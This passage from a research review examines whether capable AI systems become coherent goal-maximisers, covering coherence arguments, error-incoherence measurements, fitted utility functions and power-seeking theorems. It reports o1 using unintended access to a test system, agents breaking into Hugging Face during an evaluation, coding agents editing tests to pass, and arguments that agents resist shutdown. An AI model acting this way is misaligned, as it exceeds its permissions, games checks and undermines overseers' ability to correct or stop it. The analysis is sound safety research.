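Such agents are harder to train. A trading firm knows its profits every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so it is much easier to train an agent for profit than for legality. The firm could train a ruthless trader first and then train a second agent to imitate its legal trades, but this might double the cost. It would also be a bad plan if the ruthless trader were intelligent enough to do harm before the second agent was trained. MONA, the training method in which an overseer approves each step without seeing the results, is a small-scale attempt to reward actions directly.

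The critic accepts that competition might favour agents without such scruples, and that AI systems doing AI research might remove the scruples from their successors. These worries are serious, but they concern incentives and practical disadvantages. A developer who can accept those disadvantages faces no mathematical obstacle to building the more careful agent.

### Grace's pressure towards coherence

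Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tried to save part of the argument. She accepts that behaviour alone can't show that an agent is incoherent, since an airline that sells someone a flight to Paris and another one home hasn't exploited inconsistent preferences. But she thinks critics drew too strong a conclusion, because coherence could make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

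Her argument depends on what happens inside the agent. In one of her examples, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace gives a similar example with an AI assistant. The assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, then switches to one for 7 dollars that adds morning classes, then saves 1 dollar a week by accepting a restriction to evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for a worse membership than the original. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to start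 weighing them consistently.

Her argument needs four premises:

1. The system has something like preferences inside it, and these are more than a description of its behaviour.
2. The preferences conflict in ways that waste something the system or its makers value.
3. Something can respond to the waste. The system may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent rivals may displace it.
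4. The correction usually leaves the system with similar aims and fewer conflicts, not with strange new ones.

The last premise connects coherence to having goals. Suppose an agent is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth 10 or 15 blue ones. Grace expects it to settle on something like 12. It could also become coherent by coming to prefer the exact sequence of trades it has already made, but few correction processes would produce that preference. An agent that values a red ball at 12 blue ones is much like the old one, except that it wastes less and so gets more of what it wanted.

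Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is. She notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although a computer may be much easier to correct than a human brain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary from Grace's research project, describes some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, if it is already slightly goal-directed.

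Critics replied that nobody knows how to identify a preference except by observing what an agent does, which brings back Shah's objection. This seems too pessimistic, since researchers have already changed the plans inside a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, and have changed models' behaviour by altering their beliefs about a grader. But these methods find plans and beliefs in particular settings, not a list of conflicting preferences. The argument is weakest for a system that is mostly a collection of habits, because habits that never operate in the same situation create no conflict for the system to resolve.

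### Steering towards results

In a written exchange in 2021, Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that AI might make important scientific discoveries while having only weak or narrow goals. Yudkowsky disagreed. He was thinking of tasks so difficult that nobody could tell the system which steps to take. He thought a system could do such a task only by choosing steps based on where they lead and finding ways past obstacles its makers didn't anticipate. He also thought that having people carry out the plan would make little difference, because the dangerous part was the search that produced it.

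This claim is about steering by consequences, which isn't the same as coherence. Gravity has a kind of perfect consistency, since no one can extract net energy from it by carrying a weight round a closed loop. But gravity doesn't search for ways round obstacles. Yudkowsky claims that hard problems require this search, and that approximate coherence comes with it.

The argument has two further premises. The first is that the search is general, meaning that a system able to design a new kind of machine could also plan how to acquire money or deceive a supervisor. The second is that the system applies this ability beyond its task, treating its operators and its off switch as things it can act on.

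The most plausible premise is that hard problems require steering. A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations reached grandmaster level at chess without any search, but it relied on the steering Stockfish had already done to produce them. A problem that nobody has solved offers no such evaluations to learn from. AlphaEvolve steers by proposing programs, testing them and building on the best.

AlphaEvolve also shows why the other premises need separate support. It searches over programs and tests how well they run, and it found a better way to multiply matrices without modelling what its operators might do. Matrix multiplication is a self-contained problem, though, whereas a planner that ignored people would fail at persuading a government or running a company. This suggests that the risk depends on which hard problems people give to AI, not just on how hard they are.

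Ngo mainly complained that Yudkowsky's theory made too few predictions in advance. Yudkowsky compared his confidence to that of a physicist who rejects a perpetual motion machine without examining every wheel. The comparison is fair only if the theory is as well tested as thermodynamics. A physicist can calculate how much energy each wheel should gain or lose, but no one can yet calculate how goal-directed a system must be to reach a given level of ability.

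### Training for success

The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares relies much less on theorems. They argue that companies pay for AI that succeeds at long and varied tasks, and that training strengthens whatever led to success. On difficult tasks, this includes noticing obstacles, trying another route and not giving up, which are habits that help with almost any task. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect training to produce systems that behave as if they wanted things, even though no one intended this. They say a chess program likewise behaves as if it wanted to win, whether or not it feels anything.

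One of their examples comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. The model had to break into a program on another computer and retrieve a secret text, but that computer had failed to start because of a fault. The model scanned the network and found that the engineers had accidentally given it access to the software controlling the test machines. It used this software to start a new copy of the broken machine with an added command that printed the secret text.

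The model changed its approach when the usual one couldn't work, so its behaviour is hard to describe as a fixed habit of breaking into programs. A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

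These cases support the premise that training for success produces persistence. But the book also predicts that systems will have lasting aims of their own that differ from what their makers intended, and these cases don't show that. The o1 model was pursuing a secret it had been told to find, and there is no evidence that it still had that goal after the test. Training that produces persistence within a task may not produce goals that last across tasks. An agent trained on hour-long tasks gets no reward for what happens next month, so this training doesn't directly teach it to pursue outcomes that far ahead. However, companies are lengthening the tasks, and an agent can't succeed at a project that takes months unless it keeps its aims throughout.

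Developers also choose how to train their systems. The book's argument is strongest for training that rewards only final results and weaker for methods such as MONA. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers will use whatever works best, and rewarding results currently works very well.

### Training, competition and self-modification

Grace, Yudkowsky and Soares all predict that some process pushes capable systems towards maximising. Each prediction depends on facts about how AI develops, and none requires von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

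Training removes only the kinds of waste that it penalises. If no task offers a model the three pizza slices in turn, a preference that goes in circles doesn't lower its score, so training doesn't select against it. A model's choices are therefore likely to be most consistent in work that resembles its training. Researchers can test this, and whether stronger models are more consistent than weaker ones.

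Whether maximising helps an agent compete depends on what it maximises. Suppose two gamblers can repeatedly make an even-money bet that they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. One maximises expected money, which satisfies all four axioms, so he stakes everything each time. After ten bets his expected wealth is about six times what he started with, but he has a 99.4 per cent chance of being broke. The other maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth, so he stakes a fifth of his money each time. If he wins six of the ten bets, he ends with about 1.2 times his original sum. Knowing that an AI system is coherent therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will prosper, because that also depends on what it values and what it is competing for.

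Self-modification might have the strongest effect, because an agent that can rewrite itself can correct its inconsistencies without waiting for a developer or a rival to expose them. A system that trains its own successor could have a similar effect. Ngo accepts that a very capable agent would rarely let its utility function change, since the more capable it is, the more it would lose by pursuing a different goal. But this protects whatever preferences the agent already has. A trading agent that really cares about obeying the law has as much reason to keep that preference as a ruthless trader has to keep its love of profit. If it instead treats obeying the law as a constraint imposed by its makers, it has a reason to remove that constraint. Developers can't use a coherence theorem to work out which of these two agents training has produced.

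## How consistent present systems are in their preferences and their errors

If becoming more competent makes systems more like maximisers, stronger models should act more consistently than weaker ones. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same task many times and comparing their mistakes, and by asking models to choose between outcomes. The two kinds of test seem at first to give opposite results.

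### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model with a wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, whereas a muddled model should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study how AI systems fail. They gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

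Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a coding agent's program has to pass 25 tests. Over many attempts, the agent always passes 13 of them and fails each of the other 12 a quarter of the time. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result on each of those 12 tests is 0.75, so the squared bias is 1/16 and the variance is 3/16. Averaged over all 25 tests, the squared bias is 0.03 and the variance is 0.09, for a total error of 0.12. The error-incoherence is the share of that total due to variance, which is 0.09/0.12, or 75 per cent. Another agent might always fail the same three tests and pass the rest. Its total error is also 0.12, but its error-incoherence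 is zero because its results don't vary between attempts.

Hägele and colleagues used this squared measure for code and mainly a logarithmic version for multiple-choice questions. In summer 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models made 500 repairs to real software and answered questions on advanced science, general knowledge, and topics such as how they would react to being disconnected.

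The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains part of this, because models reason for longer on harder questions. But even among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning than usual had much more incoherent errors, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

The effect of model size depended on the experiment.

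| Experiment | Error-incoherence in larger or more intelligent systems |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 on easy general-knowledge questions | Lower |
| Qwen3 on the hardest general-knowledge questions | About the same or higher, with a noisy trend |
| Small networks trained to imitate an optimiser | Higher |
| Survey of people's opinions | Higher |

The small networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The networks always took the step with the highest predicted probability, so the variance came from different starting points rather than from random choices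 between steps.

The survey is much weaker evidence. Five people ranked 60 AI models, living things, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explained their behaviour. The more intelligent the first group thought an entity was, the less coherent the second group tended to think it was.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but does not change bias. In the coding example, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.0225 and the error-incoherence from 75 to 43 per cent. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a customer's files.

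Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently. In their blog post, they compare such failures to industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong goal by mistake. They worry that the resulting bias will come to dominate, because more capable models will make fewer errors of other kinds, so they want relatively more research on reward hacking. The coding agent that edits its tests is an example of this failure. Hägele and colleagues believe the rewards in their own tasks were not seriously misspecified.

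### Whether scatter means there is no goal

The most detailed published criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that error-incoherence is a proportion and so does not show how large the error is. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is rarely wrong, but its error-incoherence is almost 100 per cent. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero.

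If a model passes a single test with probability m, its error is 1 − m and its variance is m(1 − m), so its error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is m. A model that improves from passing half the time to passing 99 per cent of the time therefore raises its error-incoherence from 50 to 99 per cent. Larger models may be more incoherent on this measure partly because they are more reliable. This doesn't explain why incoherence also rose with longer reasoning, since models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest.

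The critic also thought the paper had overstated the results on size. For example, larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 made less incoherent errors than smaller ones on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. A co-author replied that the overall conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, but that the effect of length is extremely robust.

The ICLR 2026 abstract uses "incoherence", which the current paper changes to "error-incoherence", though its claim about model size is otherwise the same. The revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and says explicitly that the relationship between incoherence and intelligence is inconsistent. One author explained that they had measured whether errors agree across samples, not whether the errors within a single attempt fit together.

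This distinction matters for safety because an agent whose results vary a great deal between attempts can still pursue a clear goal within one. For example, an agent might cheat in one attempt out of four and spend the next 40 steps hiding the evidence each time. As one commenter pointed out, variation can even be the best way to reach a goal, since a good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random.

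Another commenter defended the measure, arguing that a system that is very good at pursuing a wrong goal would know the best way to pursue it and would usually choose that way. Highly variable failures would therefore be some evidence against such a system. This seems right if the wrong goal is always active. It is much less convincing if the goal appears only in some situations, or if the model behaves well whenever it expects a test, because then the researchers have no bias to measure.

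The results may also not extend to much longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance normally accumulates unless something corrects it, but a consistent error can accumulate faster. If each step added an independent random error with a variance of 1 and a consistent error of 0.1 in one direction, then after n steps the variance would be n and the squared bias would be (0.1n)², which is larger once n exceeds 100.

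| Steps | Variance | Squared bias | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The experiments showed the opposite trend, so any consistent pull in these models was too weak to dominate over the lengths tested. The software repairs stopped after 250 messages or an hour, so the experiments don't show what would happen over weeks. Commenters noted that AI companies are trying hard to keep models on course through long tasks. An author replied that companies are reducing the total error but not specifically targeting the share due to variance.

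### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent models' stated preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined each model's answers into a probability that it prefers one outcome to the other.

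They then fitted a utility function to these probabilities. Each outcome's utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. If x has a mean utility of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

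Larger models fitted the formula better. The largest had circular preferences among fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that chose at random. Larger models' choices about gambles also came closer to expected utility, even when the researchers gave no probabilities. For instance, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was close to the average of its utilities for the individual candidates. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

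Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models tended to give lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

One of their results fits badly with the idea of a single stable goal. They offered models 1,000 dollars immediately or a different sum after a delay, and found that larger models' choices increasingly fitted hyperbolic discounting. Under this rule, a sum that arrives after n months is worth

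sum / (1 + kn)

where k measures impatience. Let k be 1, a value chosen for illustration. Then 1,500 dollars in a month is worth 750 dollars, so the agent prefers 1,000 dollars now. But it prefers 1,500 dollars in 13 months to 1,000 dollars in 12, because they are worth about 107 and 77 dollars. A year later the same agent would change its mind and take the smaller sum. Its preferences at any one moment form a neat ranking, yet it wouldn't stick to its own plan. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether models really change their choices in this way as time passes.

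These results support the claim that more capable systems come closer to the idealised agent, at least in how they answer questions. They are weaker evidence that each model forms its own values. Larger models' utilities were also more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that models' preferences stayed consistent when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, given different option labels or preceded by unrelated text. But it also argues that deployment context changes a model's preferences, so a ranking obtained without that context may not match the model's preferences in use.

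Other research found less consistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models' judgements change with the order of the options, the wording and the method of asking. It also cites work by Xu and colleagues in which models acting as judges had circular preferences, so the candidates' ranking depended on which one served as the baseline. The paper itself proposes that one model's repeated choices combine several rankings.

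A single utility function can seem to fit a model's choices well even when the model switches between different rankings. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes X, Y, Z in 70 per cent of its answers and Z, Y, X in the other 30 per cent. It then chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z 70 per cent of the time each. A single utility function with equal variances would put X and Z twice as far apart as X and Y, and so predict that the model chooses X over Z about 85 per cent of the time. But Mazeika and colleagues calculated accuracy by checking only which option each model chose more often, so the single ranking would count as right about all three pairs.

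*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines a related task, in which a model turns a person's description of what they like into numbers. If the model estimates that one hotel is worth 120 dollars to the person and another is worth 100, then it should answer 20 dollars when asked directly how much compensation the person would need to accept the second hotel instead of the first. The paper finds that such answers don't reliably agree. This is only indirect evidence about a model's own preferences, because the model may be bad at judging someone else's.

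A model whose preferences change with context may still have a stable goal. In Højmark and colleagues' honesty test, whether the late snapshot of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A constant aim of pleasing the grader could explain much of that change in behaviour.

### When preferred outcomes don't improve the work

An idealised agent uses the same utility function to answer questions and to decide how to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that were not used in the fitting.

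The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. In the prompt, each piece was a competition entry, and a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three language models judged the two pieces without knowing which prompt had produced each. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

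| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high instead of one ranked low | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance (95 per cent confidence interval: 48.7 to 53.6 per cent). Offering a highly ranked outcome was no better than offering none.

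The models probably did equally well in both versions of the first comparison because their rankings had little influence on how they wrote. A maximiser could also do equally well in both if effort had no downside for it and both outcomes were better than no outcome, but it would then do its best each time. These models weren't doing their best, since a plea for effort improved their work.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and developers train them to do good work for any client. The models did worse work when the stated outcome was harmful, which shows that they took some account of consequences. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effect on how well they performed tasks.

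### Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not have used it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. They set tasks that combine several abilities, then compare each model's performance with what its abilities should allow.

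When Everitt and colleagues tested leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, most were not fully goal-directed, meaning that they solved fewer of the combined tasks than their measured skills would allow. For example, a model might have the skills to solve 80 per cent of the tasks but solve only 50 per cent, perhaps because it takes two measurements where ten would have been better. A model that solves 50 per cent because its skills allow no more is fully goal-directed.

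*Utility Engineering* did not measure how persistently models pursue goals. A model can rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still stop halfway through a task. It can also work hard at whatever goal a user gives it without having any lasting preferences of its own.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes of its internal activity. The agent performed well when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to achieve an intermediate goal first. It was less successful on harder tasks, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it. A measure of error-incoherence might count such distractions as noise, even though they have a cause that developers could find and correct.

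### How one model can produce all these results

A hypothetical coding agent, when asked in a short question, says in 98 cases out of 100 that it would rather repair a fault than hide it, so its stated preferences are very consistent. It then attempts the same repair 100 times. It repairs the fault in 75 attempts and edits the tests in the other 25, which gives an error-incoherence of 75 per cent. In each of those 25 attempts, it checks that the edited tests pass and tries another route if it lacks permission to change a file. Within those attempts, it steadily pursues a goal that contradicts its stated preference.

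This couldn't happen to an idealised agent with a strict preference for repairing the fault, because a single utility function determines its answers, its choice of plan and every later step. A trained network isn't guaranteed to have that link between its answers and its actions. Training rewards a model for sensible answers in conversation and for passing tests in programming tasks, and the processing it strengthens in one setting may have little influence in the other. A small random difference in sampling early in a repair can also decide which approach the agent takes, and the agent then continues from text that includes its own earlier steps.

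The kind of consistency that matters depends on the harm. An agent can steal a password or delete a database in one attempt, so it needs to pursue the same goal only until that attempt ends. A plan that takes months and involves many copies of a model requires much more consistency, because the copies have to pursue the same result across separate attempts and build on each other's work. Error-incoherence matters for such a plan because copies that fail in unrelated ways are less likely to work together by accident. But the experiments ran each attempt separately, without shared notes or messages that could carry a goal from one attempt to the next.

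## Resource-seeking and shutdown: how much of the argument needs a maximiser

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Nick Bostrom generalised this into the claim of instrumental convergence, and listed five things that would help with almost any goal: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

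Bostrom argues that having these things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Gallow doubts this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help with many of his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources.

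Omohundro, Bostrom and Gallow all have something like the idealised agent in mind. We can test how far the predictions carry over to real systems by relaxing the assumption that the agent always takes the best action and seeing which predictions still hold.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim for a Markov decision process. This is a simplified world with finitely many states, like the one in the world-model theorem, but here each state also has a reward, and the agent may be unable to leave some states. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, discounted by a factor γ at each step.

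They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front converts the total to the scale of a single reward.

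Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three such states, its power would be 3/4.

These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If we consider only an agent rewarded solely for being off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any set of rewards and count all the ways of rearranging the same numbers among the states. They prove that if one branch of the world contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another, the larger branch is optimal under at least as many rearrangements as the smaller one. It follows that, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward,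 most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

The result requires an optimal policy and an agent that sees the whole state of its world, and irregular randomness can break the match between the two branches. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so in practice some rearrangements of the reward function are likelier than others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

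### Ways of choosing among four outcomes

In a small example, shutdown leads to one outcome, and an agent that continues can bring about any of three others. We draw the utility of each outcome independently, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of having the highest utility, so a maximiser continues 75 per cent of the time.

| How the agent chooses | Chance that it continues |
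|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest utility | 75% |
| Takes the outcome with the lowest utility | 75% |
| Takes any of the four outcomes at random | 75% |
| Picks "shut down" or "continue" at random | 50% |
| Maximises, but chance decides which outcome follows "continue" | 50% |

An agent that minimises utility avoids shutdown exactly as often as a maximiser, and so does one that ignores utility. The maximiser in the last row loses this tendency because it can't control which outcome it gets if it avoids shutdown. It compares the utility of shutdown with the average of three other draws, and either is equally likely to be higher. The tendency in this example depends mostly on the agent choosing between outcomes and being able to bring about the one it chose.

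An agent that chooses an outcome at random still has to know how to reach each one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare this to driving to a random destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

Real systems usually choose from a few plans. Suppose a system generates n plans and picks the one with the highest utility. Each plan has a 1/2 chance of leading to shutdown and a 1/6 chance of leading to each of the other three outcomes.

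| Number of candidates (n) | Chance that the system continues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 75% |

A system that considers only one or two candidate plans is no more likely to continue than if it had picked its first action at random. With 100 candidates, it is practically a maximiser. But if training has made plans that avoid shutdown so rare that each candidate has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being one, a system that compares ten candidates has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of avoiding shutdown, whatever its utilities.

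### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorem to many agents that don't optimise. The agents must be what they call retargetable, which means that someone can redirect their choices by changing a setting, such as the utility function.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" describes a version of Pac-Man in which the player can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A maximiser stays alive under four of the six, and so does a minimiser. An agent that always dies has no tendency to survive, and it is not retargetable because changing its utilities doesn't change its choice. For retargetable agents in general, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many assignments lead the agent to favour the larger set as the smaller.

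Turner and Tadepalli prove this for several of the decision rules that engineers and safety researchers have proposed as milder alternatives to maximising. These rules include satisficing, taking the best of k randomly drawn outcomes, and quantilising from a starting point where all outcomes are equally likely. That starting point matters because a quantiliser that starts from human behaviour instead is unlikely to resist shutdown if the people it imitates rarely would.

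They also show why it matters whether the agent chooses outcomes or single actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions, including going down a ladder. An agent that compares only the immediate rewards of the five actions will usually choose one of the other four, even if the ladder is the only way to survive. An agent that chooses based on what will be on the screen 1,000 steps later will usually leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it.

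A trained system can have this tendency only if it encountered the outcomes in question during training. DQN, an early reinforcement-learning system from DeepMind, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards could not have made it go elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later system, could probably have learned to go almost anywhere in the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that the tendency to keep options open will therefore grow with capability.

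The prediction that agents will tend to avoid shutdown therefore holds up quite well when the assumption of optimality is relaxed. An agent can be far from optimal and still have this tendency, as long as it chooses actions by their outcomes and can bring about the outcomes it chooses.

### Resources need a stronger assumption

The claim that an agent would gather resources without limit depends much more on maximising. Suppose an agent can run a task on several servers, each with an independent one-in-two chance of completing it. With k servers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ.

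A satisficer that aims for a 95 per cent chance of success can stop at five servers, which give it 97 per cent. A maximiser would add even a twentieth server, which raises the chance by only about 0.0001 percentage points, if using servers didn't reduce its utility. But even a maximiser stops early if using them does. If each server reduces its utility by as much as one percentage point of success adds, it stops at six.

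Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled resource-seeking on a much larger scale in 2015. In their model, as Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an agent can move resources between the regions of a universe and adds up the utility it gets from each. If the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, it doesn't mind draining that region's resources, and it prefers to do so whenever they would be of any use elsewhere.

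The model explains the fear that an AI might destroy people without hating them. This fear rests on the assumptions that the agent is indifferent to people, or nearly so, and that more is always at least slightly better for it. Most tasks that developers give current systems have an end, but open-ended goals, such as raising a company's profits, come closer to the model.

### How strong the bias is

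Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. The agent may care about its own choices as well as their results. He proves that, for any two options in a single decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of decisions, the agent is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

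A simple case illustrates the bias towards keeping desires. An agent can choose between *a* and *b* if it keeps its desires, but would choose *a* if it changed them. It compares the best of two outcomes with a single other outcome, so it keeps its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. For the idealised agent, the question is settled by definition, because it uses its current utility function to score every future, including those in which its goals have changed.

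An agent can prefer having more choices without wanting to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it lives. If it can play up to nine times, it has ten plans, and only one of them avoids the gun. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the ten would pull the trigger at least once 90 per cent of the time.

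Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving technology, and he calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false". He adds that an action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

Drawbacks to avoiding shutdown can weaken the bias further. In the example with four outcomes, suppose avoiding shutdown makes the result 0.25 worse for the agent on the same scale, perhaps because it uses up time. The chance that a maximiser continues then falls from 75 to 50 per cent. If continuing left it 999 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the chance would fall from 99.9 to about 75 per cent. Defenders sometimes reply that such drawbacks would be tiny for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent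 doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the desires we were supposed to know nothing about.

### Whether trained goals resemble random draws

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that an agent with several goals won't pursue one no matter what it has to sacrifice. Thorstad wants money, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An argument that AI threatens humanity's existence therefore has to show that agents will seek enough power to disempower people permanently and will accept that result, not just that they will want some power.

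He argues that theorems about avoiding shutdown don't establish this. They may explain why an agent already doing something terrible would be hard to stop, but not why it would start.

Thorstad also questions the counting of states. He imagines designers replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the four-outcome example, nine such states would give a maximiser a 75 per cent chance of choosing Dreamland. Either this makes agents safe, and the danger has a simple remedy, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are practically the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

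This is a serious problem for equal counting, but the two sets of states may differ in a way that matters. People build AI to change things in the world, so its goals are more likely to distinguish a finished program from an unfinished one than to distinguish two ways of counting sheep.

Designers also don't choose goals at random. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that the theorems describe what would happen if nobody used any judgement in choosing a goal. If training produced an agent that gave shutdown a utility of 3 and everything else 2 or less, the agent would shut down when asked, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would make it continue.

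He is less convincing when he suggests that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly specified goal ruthlessly. His evidence is that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act in a task.

### The argument without random goals

Defenders can drop the counting argument and argue from the goals that people give to machines. In Stuart Russell's well-known example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. The coding agent from the start of the report resisted shutdown for the same reason.

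The shutdown argument assumes that an agent has a future goal, predicts that being shut down would prevent it from reaching that goal, and has some way to avoid shutdown. The agent doesn't have to maximise exactly, have random goals or wish to survive. Developers already train systems on tasks that take hours, and those tasks have goals of this kind.

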